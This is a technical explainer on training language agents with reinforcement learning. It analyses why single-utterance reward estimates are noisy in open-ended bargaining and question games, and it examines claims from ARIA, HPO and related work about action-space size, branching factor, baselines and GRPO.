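# Reward estimates for open-ended language actions: sparsity, noise and grouping by intention

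## How a language agent acts and is rewarded

A language agent is a program built on a large language model that pursues a goal by writing text. It may ask questions, haggle over a price or issue commands to other software. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, receives a numerical score for how well it went, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This method works most easily when the agent has few options and tries each many times. An agent that writes free sentences has an enormous number of options and rarely writes the same sentence twice. Researchers at Fudan University and their partners argued in 2025, and again in 2026, that this makes the training signal very noisy and that grouping sentences by intention would help.

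### Tokens, messages and the policy

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The fixed list of tokens a model can choose from is its vocabulary. For Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the list has about 128,000 entries, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again, until it draws a marker that ends the message. The probability of the whole message is therefore a product, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write as

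$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the text the model starts from, $y$ is the message, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A message of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, or "state". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to turn it on below 70°F. For a language agent, the state is the conversation so far, including any instructions, and the policy is the language model.

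### Dividing 100 dollars

One task a language agent can face is a bargaining game from the benchmark *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), adapted from a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Alice and Bob have to divide a sum of money, 100 dollars in the smallest version. Alice proposes a split and can add a few words in its favour. Bob either accepts or makes the next proposal. The money loses value each round, possibly faster for one player than for the other, and if the rounds run out, both players get nothing.

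Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ARIA*, print one such game in full. The money kept its value for Bob, the agent they had trained, and lost 20 percent a round for Alice, whom OpenAI's GPT-4o played. Alice opened with a 60–40 split. Five proposals later she accepted 42 dollars for herself and 58 for Bob. By the payoff rule her share was then worth $42 \times 0.8^5$, or about 13.76 dollars. (Bob, urging her to settle, had put it at 17.15.)

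Yang and colleagues count a game as won when the agent's payoff, after the loss of value, is higher than its opponent's. The agent receives one reward after the last message, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Bob sent three messages in that game and received a single 1 for all of them.

### Constrained and open-ended tasks

Many language agents choose from a limited set of commands rather than writing freely. A standard example is ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a version in which the instructions limit each answer to one of ten skills, including "open", "heat" and "go to". The agent fills in the objects, so there are more than ten complete commands, but the number is still finite and small. In a walkthrough from the original *ALFWorld* (2020) paper, the agent has to put a clean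 cloth in the bathtub. It goes to the countertop, takes the cloth, goes to the sink, cleans the cloth and puts it in the tub. Any other agent that solves the task has to use much the same commands.

Older text games were similar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015), He, Chen and colleagues mention one that earlier researchers had reduced to a fixed set of 222 commands. They contrast it with games whose options are written-out sentences, where the number of possible actions can grow exponentially with sentence length, but their own two test games never offered more than nine options at a time.

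In the bargaining game, the agent's action space is the set of all messages it could write, with no supplied list to choose from. Messages in the bargaining games that Shapira and colleagues collected average about 25 words, which leaves a lot of room for variation. For example, they describe two offers of the same 40–60 split, one justified by the partner's expertise and the other by the resources the proposer has already invested. These are two different actions because their texts differ.

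The words also have some effect on the result. Shapira and colleagues ran the same game with free text and without it, when players exchanged only structured offers. Free text raised efficiency, the share of the money not lost to delay, by an estimated 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the number of rounds and on what the players knew about each other. This gain is small, but a trainer who ignored wording altogether would lose it.

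Question games are also open-ended, because the agent can phrase its questions however it likes. In Twenty Questions, which Yang and colleagues also use, the agent tries to identify a hidden word from a list of 157 by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. It receives a reward of 1 if it names the word and 0 otherwise.

### One action or many

When a language agent writes a message, either the whole message or each token can be treated as an action. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt and the tokens written so far. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) compares the two. With a vocabulary of size $V$ and a message of $l$ tokens, there are on the order of $V^l$ possible messages, but only $V \times l$ token options, $V$ at each of $l$ steps. For a vocabulary of ten tokens and a message of three, that is 1,000 possible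 messages but only 30 token options.

Either a whole message or a single token can be treated as one action. *Back to Basics* (2024) favours the whole message because the reward arrives only once the message is complete. Treating each token as an action matches how the model generates text and lets a trainer give different tokens different credit. From here on, an action, or utterance, is one complete message unless tokens are mentioned.

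### From one outcome to an update

A trajectory is a full game, from the first message to the final reward. The return of a message is the total reward that comes after it. If the only reward is a 1 for a win or a 0 for a loss at the end, every message in the game has that reward as its return. Some trainers use a discount factor to shrink the return of early messages. With a factor of 0.9, the three messages in a won three-message game have returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in that order.

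The simplest rule for learning from returns is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected reward. After one game the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.
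- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the size of the step.
- $a_t$ is the agent's message in turn $t$, and $s_t$ is the conversation before it.
- $G_t$ is the return of that message.
- $b$ is the baseline, a reference value such as the average return so far.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the score, the direction in parameter space that makes this message more probable in this situation.

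The difference $G_t - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the message did than expected. Suppose the agent wins 40 percent of its games, so $b$ is 0.4. Every message then gets a weight of 0.6 in a won game and −0.4 in a lost one.

In a small example, the agent chooses between two opening offers, and one parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the first offer through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Because $\theta$ starts at 0, each offer has probability 0.5, and the score of the first offer is also 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a win after that offer moves $\theta$ to 0.3 and raises the offer's probability to about 0.57. A loss would lower the probability to about 0.45.

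In a longer game the same thing happens to every message at once. Had the printed bargaining game been part of the training data, the update would have pushed up the probability of all three of Bob's messages, the one with the wrong arithmetic included. Nothing in the formula separates the message that won the game from the messages that merely came along. (The messages share their parameters, so a push on one also moves the others, and the net changes need not be equal.)

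Treating each message as one action gives exactly the same update as treating each token as one action, provided that every token receives the return of the whole message and the messages come from the model under training. This is because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score of a message is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

Researchers used this rule on negotiating agents well before today's large models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a small network to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. They subtracted a running average of past scores from the final score and credited the result to every token the agent had written, with more weight on later tokens. After 4,086 simulated conversations, the agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against a fixed opponent that imitated people, compared with 5.4 for an agent trained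 only to imitate. Against real people, it averaged 4.3 points and the imitator averaged 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal.

### Baselines, bias and variance

Subtracting a baseline looks as if it might distort the update, but on average it does not. The probabilities of all possible messages always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

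The score averages to zero, and so does any constant multiple of it. Subtracting a baseline therefore does not change the average update, provided that the baseline in a given situation does not depend on the message it is applied to (Han and Hu). A good baseline also reduces the scatter of updates around that average.

The variance of an estimate is its scatter around its own average, and its bias is the distance of that average from the truth. Suppose a certain opening offer leads to a win in 40 percent of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the offer's true value is 0.4, but an estimate from a single game can only be 0 or 1. These estimates average 0.4 over many games, so they have no bias, but their variance is high because each one is far from 0.4. Assigning 0.5 to every offer without playing any games would give an estimate with no variance and, for this offer, a bias of 0.1.

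The most common way to reduce the scatter used to be a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected return from a situation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which doesn't use a critic. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline. With two wins in eight attempts, the baseline is 0.25, so before any rescaling each message gets a weight of 0.75 in a won game and −0.25 in a lost one.

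The group average includes the attempt it is compared with, which breaks Han and Hu's condition. They show that this only shrinks the update by a fixed factor, 7/8 for eight attempts, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets. This matters less for long conversations than a weakness GRPO shares with the plain rule above. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that GRPO spreads the final outcome evenly over all actions, so it can reinforce poor moves that happened to occur in a won game.

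### Three things called reward

The environment's reward is what the task itself pays out. In the bargaining game it is 1 or 0, and the rules fix it.

The reward estimate is the number that training uses as the worth of a particular message. Under plain REINFORCE, it is the return from the single game in which the message occurred. A trainer can compute it differently, for instance from several games, without changing the game's rules or result.

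A reward model is a separate network that reads a text and predicts its reward. Lambert describes its best-known use, training chatbots, where the environment provides no reward and a network trained on human preferences supplies it instead. Bargaining does not need a reward model for that purpose, since anyone can work out who won, but one can still be useful for scoring messages that have never been tried.

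In a variant of ARIA for question games, the game gives a reward of 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues average these rewards over similar messages to get reward estimates, then train a reward model on the averages so that it can score new messages as the agent produces them.

### The argument in short

To average over similar messages, a program needs a way to measure similarity. It usually compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. "I could live with 55 for me and 45 for you" and "How about 55–45 in my favour?" share few words, but a good embedding puts them near each other. In 2015, Ji He and colleagues trained a network to judge commands by their embeddings and found that it could handle paraphrases that were not in its training data.

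Yang and colleagues set out the case against the ordinary reward estimate in ARIA, and Jiang and colleagues restated it a year later for longer interactions. It has three steps:

1. An agent that writes free text chooses among a number of possible messages that grows exponentially with their length.
2. Training covers only a tiny part of them (ARIA collects 1,000 games per round), so most messages occur once and hardly any recur often enough to average their results.
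3. The reward estimate for a typical message therefore rests on a single 0 or 1, which makes the estimates noisy and the updates built on them inefficient.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose using embeddings to group messages that express the same intention, and giving each message its group's average reward.

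## How many utterances are possible and how many a model produces

Yang and colleagues put the size of the action space at $V^L$, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and messages of average length $L$. Their main experiments train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. Twenty tokens are therefore about 79 characters, enough for a short offer and a reason. The number of possible messages of that length is

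$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{102}$$

The average bargaining message of 25 words has roughly 35 tokens, which raises the count to about $10^{179}$.

Even if each of the 1,000 games in a round of ARIA's training supplied twenty messages, the agent would have tried only 20,000 of the $10^{102}$ possible messages. A million times as many games would still leave almost all of them untried.

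However, almost all of these strings are gibberish, which a trained model practically never writes. The count includes every message the agent could send in principle, but whether its messages repeat depends on how likely it is to send each one.

### Entropy and the branching factor

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

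$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability, and $\log n$ if $n$ options are equally likely. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective set size, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. Four equally likely tokens have an effective set size of 4. If one of the four has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the effective set size is about 2.6.

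The same formula works for whole messages. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use it to define the branching factor $B$ of a model that writes $N$ tokens:

$$B = e^{H/N}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad e^H = B^N$$

The branching factor $B$ is the effective number of next tokens per step, averaged over the message. The effective number of messages of $L$ tokens is therefore $B^L$, rather than the $V^L$ possible with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The effective number still grows exponentially with length, but with a much smaller base.

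### What alignment training does to it

Yang, Li and Holtzman compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. They used pairs from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on five tasks: exam questions, writing that avoids banned words, news articles, stories, and continuing random strings. They drew 50 outputs per prompt, sampling each token only from the most probable ones that together held 90 percent of the probability.

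Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and about tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, at the start of some outputs. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. A separate test on story writing used published checkpoints from one training pipeline. Training on example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it to 2.17.

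The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model continued. The researchers attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own text, since the decline happens even when the text has no meaning.

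### Twenty tokens again

If $n$ messages are equally likely, two samples match with probability $1/n$. A thousand samples contain 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is $499{,}500/n$. The table applies this formula to messages of twenty tokens.

| Branching factor | Where the value comes from | Effective number of messages | Expected matching pairs in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
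| 1.2 | aligned model, start of output | 38 | 13,000 |
| 2.17 | aligned model, stories | 5.4 million | 0.09 |
| 4.05 | base model, stories | 1.4 trillion | 0.0000004 |
| 12 | base model, start of output | $4 \times 10^{21}$ | practically none |

With a branching factor of 1.2, each message would occur about 26 times, often enough to average its results. At 2.17 there would probably be no repeats, since the first repeat becomes likely only when the branching factor falls to about 1.9. For each message to occur at least ten times on average, the branching factor has to be below 1.26.

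Message length matters just as much. At 1.2 effective choices per token, a 35-token message has about 590 effective versions, so each would appear fewer than two times on average in 1,000 samples. These figures assume that all 1,000 samples are replies to the same conversation. Later in a game they rarely are, because the number of possible conversations grows with every turn.

The figure of 1.2 describes the opening of an output, where aligned models often use stock phrases such as "Sure", so it should not be taken as the rate for a whole negotiation. An agent in mid-game must also react to the other side, and surprises widen its range of likely replies. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested this with short planning tasks, including one about a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package. When the next message was about a blocked corridor instead of normal progress, the branching factor of the model's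 reply rose. The effect was largest in the less aligned models and sometimes close to zero in the most heavily aligned.

Sampling settings also affect these figures. The researchers cut off the least probable tokens at each step, so their figures leave out part of what a model can write. If the cut removed a full 10 percent of the probability every time, only $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent, of the twenty-token messages that a model writes without the cut would fall inside the measured set. Lowering the temperature narrows the choice by favouring the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly the same branching factor on science exam questions before alignment (1.31) as after it (1.28).

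The researchers describe their absolute values as lower bounds, because a limited number of samples misses rare outputs. Their estimate for one model kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. Ratios between a base model and its aligned version are more reliable.

### Counting repeats

The effective set size can be much smaller than the number of different messages an agent can produce. Suppose an agent opens with the same sentence 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of a million others with equal probability. The effective set size is about 5.5, but in 1,000 games the agent would use the common sentence about 900 times and about 100 other sentences, nearly all of them once.

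For unequal probabilities like these, the chance that two samples coincide is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$\sum_y p(y)^2$$

In the example, the chance that two sampled sentences match is 0.81, almost entirely because of the one common sentence. This chance is never smaller than 1 divided by the effective set size, so the table's figures for matching pairs are minimums for a given branching factor. Even when the chance of a match is high, many sentences can have only one outcome each.

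A different measure, the Good-Turing estimate, shows how much of the agent's behaviour the data have not covered. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing, and dates from 1953. If $f_1$ of $n$ samples are messages that occur exactly once, then

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

estimates the probability that the next sample will be new. The reasoning is short. Take any one sample out of the collection and pretend that it came last. It would have been new at that point exactly if no other sample matches it. The share of samples without a match is therefore the average chance that the last one was new.

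In the example, $f_1/n$ is about 100/1,000, or 0.1, which is the true probability of producing something other than the common sentence. The estimate has a small bias because the reasoning gives the chance of something new after $n-1$ samples instead of $n$. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The chance being estimated also varies little from one dataset to the next. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in a dataset of 1,000 independent samples it exceeds its average by 0.1 or more with a probability of at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

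Estimating how many different messages exist is much harder. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good-Turing estimate to derive a formula that multiplies the number of different items seen by $n/(n-f_1)$. For the example, this gives $101 \times 1{,}000/900$, or about 112 sentences, when there are a million and one. If every sample is different, the formula divides by zero.

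McCabe and colleagues count the different meanings among a model's answers, rather than the different wordings. They draw ten answers to a question, group answers that imply each other into one class, and estimate how many classes they have missed. The entropy of the observed classes alone was too low on average. Correcting for missed classes brought it closer to a reference value from 100 answers. The correction uses a second estimator when all ten answers fall into different classes.

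### What ARIA reports about repeats

Yang and colleagues write that in a large action space most actions are sampled only once, and they use this to explain why the rewards in their data cluster near 0 and 1. They don't say how many, and "most actions" could mean most of the different sentences or most of the messages sent. These can differ widely. In the example with the common opening sentence, 99 percent of the different sentences occur once, but they make up only 10 percent of the messages. If Yang and colleagues mean different sentences, a few sentences that were each sampled many times could still dominate the training set. The Good-Turing share of the messages, calculated separately for each situation, would show whether the claim also holds for messages.

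It is plausible that a model's sampled messages of 25 words would all be different. Such a message is about 35 tokens long, and even a branching factor of 1.5 per token gives about 1.5 million effective messages. If these were equally likely, 1,000 samples would probably contain no repeat.

A model's answers can also repeat much of the same content while rarely repeating the exact wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports on 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose intermediate training stages are public. Measured with embeddings, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the two fully trained chat versions. The variety of words and phrases stayed level or increased. In story writing, one version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to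 0.80, while the average distance between the meanings of its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

None of the 15 tasks was a negotiation, and counting varied phrases does not measure how often exact utterances repeat. Still, grouping by intention would be useful for an agent that fits this pattern and says a few things in many ways. The branching factor cannot reveal the pattern because it counts two wordings of one offer as two options.

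### The case that variance matters less

If a model's choices are this narrow, variance may be a smaller problem than the size of the action space suggests. Ahmadian and colleagues made this argument in *Back to Basics* in 2024, before either ARIA or the branching factor study. Earlier research had found that REINFORCE has high variance in large action spaces such as language, but they argued that those findings came from models that started from random or weak parameters. A pretrained model that has also learned from example answers starts with most of its probability on a few tokens per step, so destructively large and noisy updates are much less likely.

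After the first token of an answer, a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens put about 60 percent of the probability at each step on the single most probable token, and more than 90 percent on the top 16.

They also tested how much reducing variance helps. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method with a critic, has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Lower values rely more on the critic's predictions, which reduces variance but adds bias. A value of 1 uses the full observed return, which gives the highest variance and the least bias. They tried values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each decrease.

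This is good evidence that a trainer should not accept just any bias to get a less noisy signal. It is weaker evidence about how often messages repeat, because complete messages can almost never recur even when the model has few likely choices at each step. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.6 at every step, the most probable twenty-token message would have a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

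The setting was also easier than bargaining. The model wrote one answer to one prompt, and a reward model scored it, so the same answer to the same prompt always got the same score. In a bargaining game, the same offer can lead to a win or a loss, depending on what the other player does.

Later studies confirmed the concentration but found that it causes trouble of its own. GRPO learns from differences between several attempts at one task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of its update when rewards are 0 or 1. With $k$ successes in $G$ attempts, the update equals

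$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

times the difference between the average scores of the successful and the failed attempts ("score" in the sense of a gradient). For eight attempts this factor is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one and 0 with none or eight. An agent that wins 95 percent of the time gets eight wins out of eight in about two thirds of its groups, and learns nothing from those.

Even attempts that look different may give a model much the same training signal. *SALT* (2026) reports that the gradients of different attempts in GRPO-style training lie largely along a few shared directions and partly cancel out. Adding attempts raised the effective number of independent signals only up to a point.

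Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, found a related problem in models that reason at length before answering. They started with a type of training that rewards a model according to the probability it gives to the correct answer after its reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, attempts that ended in right and wrong answers received nearly the same reward. This failure does not carry over to ARIA's tasks, because a win or loss in a bargaining game does not depend on the model's own probabilities.

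## Why an utterance seen once gives a noisy reward estimate

Suppose an opening offer leads to a win with probability $p$. The result of one game is 1 or 0 and has variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ independent games has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the reward estimate (the square root of its variance) is 0.5 after one game, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1, and 0.05 after 100 games.

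A trainer wants to know which of several offers is better. Say one offer wins 50 percent of games and another wins 60 percent. If the agent tries each once, the better offer comes out ahead 30 percent of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 20 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. Telling them apart reliably takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

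games with each offer. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The requirement rises steeply as the gap narrows: offers that win 50 and 70 percent of games need about 91 games each, and offers that win 50 and 51 percent need about 39,000. A round of 1,000 games, as in ARIA, is enough to compare two offers that differ by ten points, but not hundreds of them.

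However, a policy gradient method can learn from very noisy reward estimates for single utterances. It adds up many small updates, each of which points slightly in the right direction on average, so the combined update can still be usable.

### Sparse rewards and noisy rewards

Sparsity and noise are different problems, although Yang and colleagues treat sparse rewards as the cause of the high variance. Rewards are sparse if most episodes return 0, or if the agent receives nothing until the end. They are noisy if the same action in the same situation gets different returns.

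A combination lock with 10,000 codes has sparse rewards without noise. Only one code opens it, but that code always works, so trying any code once shows whether it is the right one. Betting on coin flips has noisy rewards that are not sparse. Bargaining gives a reward only at the end, so it is sparse in that sense, but an agent that wins 40 percent of its games often gets a reward of 1. The agent's main problem is noise, which comes from the opponent's replies and from its own later messages.

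With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance falls as success becomes rarer, from 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent to about 0.01 at 1 percent. The noise grows only relative to the success rate; at 1 percent, the standard deviation is about ten times the rate.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a good move can still end in a loss because of a later mistake. They write that the resulting variance can grow exponentially with the number of turns. This is impossible for a return of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 0.25, but the effect of a single move on the outcome can shrink exponentially. Suppose that a wrong first move always loses, and that after a right one the agent must also get every later turn right, with a probability of 0.9 each time. The right first move then raises the chance of winning from 0 to 73 percent in a game of four turns, but only to 14 percent in a game of twenty.

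### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because each reward then equals the group's average. For $G$ attempts with success rate $p$, the probability of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance that all of them get the same reward is under 1 percent at a success rate of 50 percent, 43 percent at 10 percent, and 92 percent at 1 percent. The rewards in such a group have no noise, but they also give no information about which attempts were better.

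*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward sparsity" for the case in which every attempt fails because the task is too hard. This can be common. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35 percent of tasks produced no learning signal in its training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. There is also no learning signal when every attempt at a task succeeds, and *EchoRL* (2026) reports that this becomes more frequent as a model improves.

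When every attempt in a group fails, Wang and colleagues let the model try again with a strategic hint. Zhang and colleagues add a few attempts at a time until one succeeds. If the results are still identical, they replace the observed success rate of $c$ out of $n$ with $(c+1)/(n+2)$. After eight failures, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so each attempt gets a small negative weight. This restores an update but does not show which of the eight failures came closest to success.

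None of this depends on how many messages are possible. An agent with only two commands and a 1 percent success rate would have just as many empty groups.

### Longer games and a fixed baseline

If an agent chooses from a set of messages $\mathcal{A}$ in each of $T$ turns, it has $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ possible sequences. Even ten commands give 10,000 sequences in four turns. Jiang and colleagues see this growth as one reason why long interactions are hard to learn from. To analyse the noise, they split the variance of the update from one message into two factors:

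$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(a)\rVert^2 \mid s\big] \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat Q - b \mid s\big)$$

Here $\hat G = g(a)(\hat Q - b)$ is the update, $g(a)$ is the score of message $a$, $\hat Q$ is the observed return and $b$ is the baseline in situation $s$. The first factor is the average squared length of the score, and the second is the variance of the return after subtracting the baseline.

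Their proof assumes that score and return are uncorrelated, and one step treats them as independent. If that were strictly true, the choice of message would be unrelated to the result, so the average update would be zero and the agent would have nothing to learn. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately studies a case like this by training models on random rewards unrelated to their responses, and the expected gradient is zero.

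The formula is a good approximation when one message has little influence on the outcome. For example, suppose the agent with one parameter picks either of two offers with probability 0.5, so that the score is 0.5 or −0.5. If the offers win 60 and 50 percent of games and the baseline is 0.55, the formula gives a variance of 0.0619, close to the true value of 0.0613. If one offer always won and the other always lost, the formula would give 0.0625 with a baseline of 0.5, but the true variance would be zero because every game would produce the same update.

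Jiang and colleagues also show, without needing that assumption, that a baseline that is off by $d$ from the best possible one adds $d^2$ times the average squared score to the variance. The best baseline is usually close to the expected return from the current situation, but GRPO uses the average result from the start of the task for every later turn.

Suppose an agent that answers questions with a search engine succeeds 40 percent of the time overall. Its chance of success rises to 80 percent after a useful search and drops to 10 percent after a failed one. The variance below is in multiples of the average squared score.

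| Situation | Variance with the right baseline | Added by a fixed baseline of 0.4 | Added by no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a useful search (0.8) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| After a failed search (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The fixed baseline doubles the variance in both situations. After a failed search it does more harm than having no baseline at all.

To check whether this mismatch occurs in practice, Jiang and colleagues ran a search agent over several turns, grouped situations in which it had received identical observations, and estimated the chance of success for each group. As they raised the maximum number of turns, these chances could move further from GRPO's fixed baseline. This is a good reason to expect trouble in long games, but the trouble depends on the number of turns, and a small set of commands would not prevent it.

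### Testing the claim about the action space

ARIA and its successor HPO both attribute the noise to the enormous number of possible messages. Jiang and colleagues, who developed HPO, write of "unbounded variance in exponentially large language action spaces". We can check this directly for the plain REINFORCE update.

Suppose the agent writes $H$ tokens in a whole game and receives a final reward $R$ between 0 and 1. Let $X_t$ be the score of token $t$. Without a baseline, the update is

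$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t$$

1. Given the text before it, the score of a token averages to zero, just as the score of a whole message does.
2. When the model draws token $t$, the score $X_j$ of any earlier token is already settled. The product $X_j \cdot X_t$ therefore also averages to zero, so the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated.
3. When we square the sum, all cross terms drop out on average. If the average squared score of a token is at most $C$, then

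$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t \rVert^2 \le CH$$

4. Since $R^2$ is at most 1 and a variance is never larger than the average square, $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \le CH$.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. The resulting bound does not include the number of possible messages. Lengthening a message from 20 to 40 tokens squares that number, from about $10^{102}$ to $10^{204}$, but only doubles the bound. The bound also holds with a fixed baseline between 0 and 1, but not with GRPO's group average.

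The size of the vocabulary could still be hidden in $C$. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, calculated the average squared score for a simple policy in which each action has its own parameter:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \rVert^2 = 1 - \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)^2$$

The sum on the right is the probability that two samples match. The resulting value is 0.5 for two equally likely actions, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for 1,000. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that large action spaces can have substantially higher gradient variance early in training. That is true compared with two actions, but the value cannot exceed 1, and most of the increase occurs between two and ten actions.

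Another argument from Jiang and colleagues concerns rare actions. The gradient of $\log \pi$, called the score, is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so it seems to explode as the probability approaches zero. In a language model, however, the gradient of a token's probability is proportional to that probability, and dividing by $\pi$ cancels that factor. A model computes a number called a logit for each option, then converts these numbers into probabilities. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that if the gradient of every logit has length at most $B$, the score has length at most $2B$, however rare the action.

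Rare tokens can disturb training more than common ones. In Takashiro and colleagues' simple policy, when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squared score is 0.02 for the common token and 1.62 for the rare one. Leaving out improbable samples may therefore help, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, though the disturbance is bounded.

Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, a motor-driven pendulum and a running robot. They divided the variance of the update by the squared length of the average update. This ratio, called the noise scale, is roughly the number of episodes a batch needs for the noise to be no larger than the signal. Lengthening episodes 40-fold, from 5 to 200 steps, raised GRPO's noise scale about 41-fold for the pendulum, from 13 to 533, and about 28-fold for the robot, from 144 to 4,032.

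The actions in both tasks are forces that can take any value within a range, so the agent has infinitely many possible actions at every step. The noise scale was still finite. It was 4 to 11 times larger for the robot, which needs six forces at once, than for the pendulum, which needs one, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Where the number of messages does matter

A trainer has to rely on samples when the action space is huge. If an agent has only ten commands and the trainer knows the value of each, the trainer can compute the exact average update by adding up ten terms. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) rules out such a sum over whole texts for a related gradient, because there are too many possible sequences.

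The number of actions also matters if a trainer wants to estimate the worth of each one separately. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) includes a lower bound for $K$ unrelated actions, one of which is better than all the others by $\epsilon$. For any method of finding the best one, there is a case in which it picks wrongly at least a third of the time unless it makes at least

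$$\frac{K}{70\,\epsilon^2}$$

trials. In the hard case, one action succeeds with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$ and all others with probability 0.5, so trying one reveals nothing about the rest. With an advantage of ten points and 5.4 million effective messages, the estimate for twenty tokens at a branching factor of 2.17, this comes to 7.7 million games.

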